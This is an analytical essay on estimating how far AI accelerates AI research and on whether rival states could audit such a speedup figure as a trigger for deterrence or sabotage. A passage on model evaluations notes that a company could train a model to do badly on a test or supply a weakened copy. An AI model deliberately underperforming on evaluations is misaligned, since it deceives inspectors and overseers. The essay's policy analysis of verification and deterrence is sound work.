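In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps improve AI, but argues that the data show no sign of a coming explosion. He estimates that the feedback loop between better AI and faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and writes that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

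The steady rise of the public ECI supports him, but acceleration might not be visible yet, partly because it takes time for the use of AI to produce results. If AI helps with an experiment in March, the findings may improve a training method in June and a released model in November. A feedback loop could therefore become self-sustaining some months before it shows up in any public score.

The other reason is that new ideas may be getting harder to find, in which case progress would have slowed without AI. Suppose the ECI rose by 15 points this year, the same as in earlier years, but would have risen by only 10 without AI. AI then sped up progress by 1.5x, even though the trend didn't change. This explanation is hard to test, because the trend would also be steady if AI had no effect and research had not become harder. A steady trend therefore can't rule out a speedup, but it isn't evidence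 of one.

METR's assessment, published after Naam's essay, is a more direct challenge. If his figure means that each step of progress now leads to another 0.1 to 0.2 of a step, the repeated effects add up to a multiplier of 1/(1 − 0.1) to 1/(1 − 0.2), or about 1.1x to 1.25x. An AI multiplier of 1.67x would correspond to 0.4 of a step, so the loop would need to be only 2.5 times as strong for each step to lead to another full step. The low end of METR's range, a pace of 1.3x with 80% of the increase due to AI, gives a multiplier of 1.23x, which is consistent with Naam's figure.

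These numbers depend on a very simple model, which assumes that all delayed effects have already arrived. Still, they show that Naam and METR disagree less than their headlines suggest. Even 0.4 is below 1, so a company could move twice as fast as before without a self-sustaining loop. METR saw no strong bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the same blogger warns readers not to let their forecasts depend on the exact set of points on the AECI graph.

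### Why the share of work that AI leads is not a speedup

In September 2026, Anthropic published a different kind of figure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic calculates it with its R&D Automation Index, which draws on Slack messages and other work records. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (work without AI) to AL5 (work AI does with no human involved).

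At AL4, the "leads" level, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of the task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The index describes work people actually did, so it needs no counterfactual baseline. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic believes other developers could produce the same chart from their own data and have a third party validate it. But the index measures who did the work, and a speedup also depends on how long the work took.

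The same shares of work at each level can give very different speedups. Suppose 26% of the work is at AL4, 64% is at AL3 and AI doesn't affect the other 10%. If supervising and correcting Claude takes as long as doing the work by hand, the speedup is 1x. If AL4 work takes a tenth of the old time and AL3 work takes half, the total falls to 0.026 + 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.446 of the old time, a speedup of 2.2x.

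The share can also rise because AI adds work. If a team does 100 tasks by hand and Claude then leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%. The original 100 tasks take as long as before, and the extra 35 may be Cadillac tasks with little value.

Anthropic staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions. If so, much of the speedup may come from AL3 work, which the 26% excludes. Chan and colleagues separate measures of how far AI has automated research from measures of how fast AI progresses, because neither can replace the other.

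## Could rival states audit a speedup figure?

A government might want to know how much AI speeds up a rival's research because a difference in pace can quickly become a large lead. If two countries start level and one doubles its pace, after a year it leads by a year of progress at the old pace. If its pace instead rises tenfold, it gains the same lead in about six weeks.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use a tenfold speedup to illustrate this danger. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI projects before the rival could build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They propose to turn this threat of sabotage into a stable form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states make their threats clear, escalate in steps and inspect each other's data centres.

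In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney lists forms the sabotage might take, from cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centres and even nuclear strikes. He estimates a 25% chance that such threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months. He gets this figure by multiplying three rough guesses: that China would expect a US superintelligence to disempower it (70%), that it would then act (60%), and that the US would back down (60%).

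### Why a trigger might use a speedup

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly want to deter "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research and development. Whether a project counts depends on who does the research, not on how fast it goes.

A rival state that waits for AI research to become fully autonomous before responding could respond late. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, although Anthropic had rated none of its research as fully autonomous. A rival watching only for full autonomy would have missed that change. It is also hard to say when research becomes autonomous. Delaney calls self-improvement a fuzzy and continuous red line and notes that a country could add computing power and enlarge its training runs in steps too small to provoke a response.

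Timing matters because sabotage takes preparation. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, argues that autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give months to years. They add that if full autonomy proved too late a trigger for sabotage, better transparency would let states commit to earlier triggers. A speedup multiplier is a natural candidate, since it could rise well before research becomes fully autonomous.

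Company safety policies already contain speedup thresholds, but the best-known public rules on advanced AI don't seem to. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) find that neither the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's SB 53 does much to reveal how far AI has automated AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the California law makes large developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute. Neither duty includes reporting a speedup multiplier. Toner and colleagues published in January 2026, so rules adopted later that year could go further.

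Toner and colleagues cite a 2024 statement in which Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed international red lines for AI. The first on the list is "autonomous replication or improvement". Like intelligence recursion, this term describes an activity without specifying a rate.

### What an auditor has to establish

An audit of a speedup figure between rival states would have to establish three things:

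- The records are authentic, so nobody has invented or altered them.
- The records are complete, so nobody has left out a team, a model or a data centre.
- Both states accept the model that turns the records into a baseline without AI.

Technical tools can help inspectors check that records are authentic. Each month, a company could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its code records, which is a short number computed from the files that would change if the files did. Inspectors could recompute the fingerprint later to confirm that the company hadn't altered the records since. They could not tell whether the records were already false when the company took the fingerprint, or whether it kept a second set elsewhere.

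Completeness is harder to verify, because inspectors have to rule out things they have never seen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) splits the problem for computing power in two. A country might secretly use chips it has declared, or it might have undeclared chips, either inside a known data centre or somewhere else. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and truthfully reports that 15% of them run AI for its own research. If it also has 20,000 hidden chips used only for that purpose, the true share is 35,000 out of 120,000, or 29%. The reported share would be about half the true one, even though every record the inspectors saw was authentic.

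Whether the records are authentic and complete is a question of fact, but two states could agree on that and still disagree about the speedup, because no record shows how fast the research would have gone without AI.

### A dispute in which nobody lies

Suppose that two states agree that AI must not double the pace at which a company finds better methods. Inspectors then confirm that a company's engineers merge eight times as much code per person as they did before AI, the increase that Anthropic has reported. To get from code to pace, both sides use the simplest formulas from the earlier sections, which combine into one:

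R&D multiplier = (8 / w)^(s × e)

w is the wordiness factor (how many lines AI uses for what used to take one), s is the share of researchers' time spent coding before AI, and e is the labour exponent from Greenblatt's formula. As before, the R&D multiplier excludes gains from larger training runs.

| Assumptions | Coding share | Wordiness factor | Labour exponent | Researcher uplift | R&D multiplier |
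|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 2.57 | 0.4 | 1.4x | 1.15x |
| Middle | 0.5 | 1.83 | 0.55 | 2.1x | 1.5x |
| High | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 3.5x | 2.1x |

The two states could reach opposite conclusions without either one lying. The inspected state could defend the low values and report a speedup of 1.15x, well within the agreement, while its rival could defend the high values and report 2.1x, which would breach it. The wordiness factors of 1.83 and 2.57 come from METR's 2025 trial, but researchers have no firm measurements of the other two quantities.

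Only a small part of the range is above 2x. To get a figure that high, the rival would need high values for both the coding share and the labour exponent, because their product would have to exceed one third even if AI's code were no wordier than a person's. A 1.5x limit would cause more trouble, because the middle row falls almost exactly on it. The result also depends on what the agreement counts as progress. If it included progress from larger training runs, and these supplied a third of the total, as Greenblatt assumes, the high result would fall from 2.1x to 1.7x, and no combination of values in the table would exceed 2x.

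An audit could reduce the uncertainty in some of the assumptions. Engineers from both states could estimate the wordiness factor by comparing samples of code from before and after AI, if the company let them read it. Estimating the coding share requires knowing how people spent their time several years ago, which few companies recorded. The labour exponent would have to come from experiments, because it isn't in any company's records.

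The two governments could instead write fixed values into the agreement, so that anyone calculating the multiplier from the code records would get the same answer. But negotiators would know their own companies' records and would push for values that kept those companies under the limit. Fixed values would also go out of date as AI wrote more concise code or began to help with other parts of the job.

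Better data may not settle the underlying disagreement either. Toner and colleagues report on a July 2025 workshop of people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Some participants expected automation to keep accelerating progress, while others expected it to run into a bottleneck. Both groups could explain away evidence against their view. When AI takes over more research tasks, people who expect acceleration see full automation getting closer. Sceptics reply that AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and that the remaining tasks will hold back progress.

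Delaney thinks influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence. If so, the two governments might interpret the same audited records very differently. Speedup estimates can vary widely even when everyone cooperates. METR's range for Anthropic, for example, was 1.1x to 2.9x.

### What each method needs, and how a company could distort it

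A state could choose among the methods that researchers already use. They differ in how much inspectors would have to see.

| Method | Access that inspectors need | What the access could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Researchers, their real tasks and the newest AI tools | Current projects and unreleased models |
| Staff survey | A full staff list and private interviews | Who works on what, and how well the tools work |
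| Output records | Code and personnel records from before AI to the present | Training methods, if inspectors can read the code |
| Trend in model scores | Every model, including internal ones, and the date each was ready | How far the company is ahead of its released models |

The inspected side would usually want to report a low figure. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation even to their own government, for fear of government intervention. The threat of foreign sabotage is a much stronger motive. But a high figure can also be useful. Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to attract investment, and a state might exaggerate its speedup to persuade a rival that catching up is impossible. If a company reported a 4x speedup to investors and 1.2x to inspectors, it would have to explain the difference, though the two figures might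 measure different things.

The company could lower the result of a trial by choosing tasks that AI helps with less. Suppose AI makes 60% of a laboratory's work, measured in hours without AI, four times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. A trial on a fair sample of tasks would find a speedup of 1/(0.6/4 + 0.4) ≈ 1.8x. If only 20% of the work in the trial were work that AI speeds up, the result would be 1/(0.2/4 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2x, even though every recorded time was genuine. Inspectors could prevent this by drawing tasks at random from the laboratory's list, but they would then see what the laboratory was working on. The company could also lower the result by giving participants an older model than its staff normally use. To raise the result, it could pick researchers who are out of practice at working without AI.

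Surveys would reveal the least to a rival. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of such data as low, because opinions are of little use to competitors. But employees who know that a high answer could bring a cyberattack on their data centre have a reason to give a low one, even if no manager tells them to. Surveying only the most enthusiastic teams would push the figure up instead. The two states could agree in advance on the wording, which strongly affected the answers in METR's survey. Inspectors could also interview employees alone, though this would not protect them from a government that punishes the wrong answer.

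Output records have an advantage over the other methods because the older ones date from before anyone thought of using them for an audit, when the company had no reason to falsify them. Recent records are easier to distort. If 1,000 engineers each merge eight times as much code as before, the company could reduce the increase per contributor to about 4x by having another 1,000 employees merge one line each. It could also keep experimental code outside the shared codebase, where a count of merged lines would miss it. To raise the figure, it could encourage wordy code.

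A trend in model scores is misleading if inspectors see only released models, because companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. Suppose a company's internal models start to improve twice as fast, but over a year its release delay grows from nothing to six months. Its released models will have improved at exactly the old pace during that year. METR's estimate for Anthropic rose once it included internal models.

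Toner and colleagues warn that an enormous acceleration could happen secretly inside companies and become visible only once the resulting systems began to act outside those companies. They consider the gap between internal and released models one of the easier indicators to collect. But existing law may not require companies to report it, and the EU's AI Act might not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

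Inspectors allowed to test the internal models would still need to know that the results were authentic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists authentic model evaluations as one of its three verification goals. A company could hand over a weakened copy of its best model, or train the model to do badly on the test. It could also inflate the scores by training models specifically for the benchmark.

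### Inputs that are easier to check

Auditing would be easier if states monitored what goes into research instead of how much faster it gets. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of research automation, and several of these only describe what a company is doing now. Four of them are especially relevant to an agreement.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Other things that could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
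| Distribution of computing power among research activities and customers | Moderate to high | High | More efficient models, customer demand |
| Capital share, the percentage of R&D spending that goes to computing power | High | Moderate | Chip prices, larger training runs, waste |
| Number and seniority of AI researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Funding, the job market, a new strategy |
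| How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | New company priorities |

The distribution of computing power is probably the most informative of these. If a company runs many AI agents in its own research, internal inference (running finished models for its own use) should take up more of its chips. Comparing internal inference with inference for paying customers helps separate automation from the company's general growth. Companies already track their chips closely to control costs, so they would mainly need to sort the uses into categories. Chan and colleagues suggest that software could label each job sent to a data centre.

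Capital share is easier to report, because companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes, and it reveals less about their methods. But it can rise even when AI contributes nothing new to the research. If a company spends $60 million on computing power and $40 million on everything else, its capital share is 60%. If the price of computing power then doubles and nothing else changes, the company spends $120 million out of $160 million on computing power, and its capital share rises to 75%.

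Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with totals for the whole industry, to limit what these reports give away. They name computing power and capital share as promising candidates. Industry totals would protect individual companies' information, but could hide the company that a rival state fears. Suppose five companies of equal size each use 10% of their computing power for internal AI research, and one of them raises its share to 50%. The industry figure would rise only from 10% to 18%, the same as if all five had raised their shares to 18%.

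Research on verifying AI agreements has also concentrated on computing power. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the data centres for advanced AI are too large and give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is about how to locate AI chips and check that known chips are not running a large training run.

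To tell whether chips are speeding up research, an inspector would have to know what they are used for, which is far more sensitive than where they are. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, declarations about the use of chips would contain a laboratory's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and algorithms, which are its most valuable secrets, while declarations of ownership would help competitors much less.

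A ban on large training runs might also miss automated research. A large workforce of AI research agents would use most of its computing power to run finished models and many smaller experiments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore aims to check deployment as well as development, including claims about what a country did not do. Such checks would cover AI research agents only if inspectors could account for nearly all large-scale computing.

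Even perfect records of inputs such as computing power, spending and headcount would not show how much AI speeds up a company's research. If one company's new model does twice as much useful research with the same chips, its research can speed up while all of those inputs stay the same. Another company might devote half its chips to AI agents that achieve little, and a cap on internal inference would restrict that company but not the first.

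Chan and colleagues also point out that many of their metrics lag behind events, because they measure automation that has already happened. They add that the relationship between automation and progress may be very uneven. AI could do almost all of a company's research while the need for people to choose the direction still limited progress. If AI then took over that last step, progress could accelerate dramatically with hardly any change in the metrics.

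The advantage of limiting an input is that states can agree on when someone has broken the limit. If a treaty caps the share of computing power used for internal AI research at 20%, inspectors only need to show that the true share is, say, 25%. They don't have to estimate what would have happened without AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes a similar compromise. It discusses limits on training compute because AI safety is still too poorly understood to write an agreement that directly restricts dangerous development.

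### How far existing audits are from this

Outside checks of AI companies happen mostly by invitation. For example, METR's staff worked inside Anthropic as evaluators. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could hire outside organisations to run staff surveys by a standard procedure, and share the most sensitive figures only with auditors or a few government officials. Independent organisations already run benchmark tests that can confirm or contradict a company's results.

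Toner and colleagues describe the available data as patchy and almost entirely voluntary. They note that US officials could collect more through voluntary partnerships with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works with AI companies, or compel companies to supply it under laws such as the Defense Production Act. Workshop participants with government experience said companies were fairly willing to share information informally. Strict legal duties might make companies more guarded, because lawyers would have more say over each disclosure. Toner and colleagues also suggest protecting employees who report dangerous but legal activities, since most whistleblower laws cover only illegal conduct.

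A foreign inspector would lack much of what made METR's work possible. Anthropic agreed to let METR in and trusted it with secrets, but still redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An inspector from a rival state would need a right of access that the company couldn't withdraw, and would report to a government that could use the secrets to catch up. Employees would probably speak less freely. Readers who trust METR may accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence, but a government deciding whether to attack another country's data centres would have little reason to accept one on those terms.

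AI could automate some of the inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres. In principle, an AI system could also read confidential records and report to the rival state only whether the company had broken a rule. Both governments would have to trust that system, and its designers would still need a formula for calculating the baseline.

Arms control offers some precedent. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but notes that the equipment and trust behind such arrangements took decades to build. It considers AI harder to monitor because training runs use general-purpose equipment and are easier to hide than missile silos. Countries also have a strong incentive to cheat, since one that continues while others pause could take the lead. Anthropic nevertheless expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably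 did the same.

### Whether a rough trigger is enough

Supporters of deterrence don't think they need an exact figure. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can work even when nobody knows precisely what would set it off. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and countries seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot one down, but the possibility probably makes it more cautious.

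Intelligence agencies could supply much of the information needed to audit a rival's speedup figure. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, so a capable state could learn a good deal without permission. Spies might also find records that a company would hide from inspectors. Toner and colleagues suggest that the US and its allies consider using intelligence to follow research automation at foreign companies. But stolen records can be incomplete or planted, and even a full and genuine set would leave the baseline open to dispute.

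Critics, including Iskander Rehman and colleagues (cited by Hendrycks and Khoja), warn that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead a state to sabotage the rival prematurely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would make the situation dangerously unstable.

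Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage even without a formal system of deterrence. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that a numerical trigger would make things safer. A published threshold of 2x could pressure leaders to act when an estimate crosses it, even if they doubted the estimate. The argument for ambiguity therefore also counts against making a speedup multiplier the formal trigger.

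METR's 95% confidence interval for the change in Anthropic's pace, 1.5x to 2.8x, gives an idea of how often such a trigger could misfire. Suppose inspectors could measure AI's own effect with the same relative error, the agreed line was 2x, and the true multiplier was 1.6x. About 8% of their estimates would fall above the line. Across four assessments with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 29%. If the true multiplier were 2.4x, each assessment would have about a 13% chance of missing the breach. Real errors would probably be larger, because this calculation leaves out disputes over the baseline and attempts to deceive the inspectors.

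The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate gradually, and a rough estimate could reasonably prompt a request for an explanation or a closer inspection, which would do little harm if the estimate were wrong. Sabotage would need stronger evidence, such as proof that a rival had hidden a large data centre or used a huge number of AI systems to build their successors. Inspectors or spies could confirm either without estimating a speedup.
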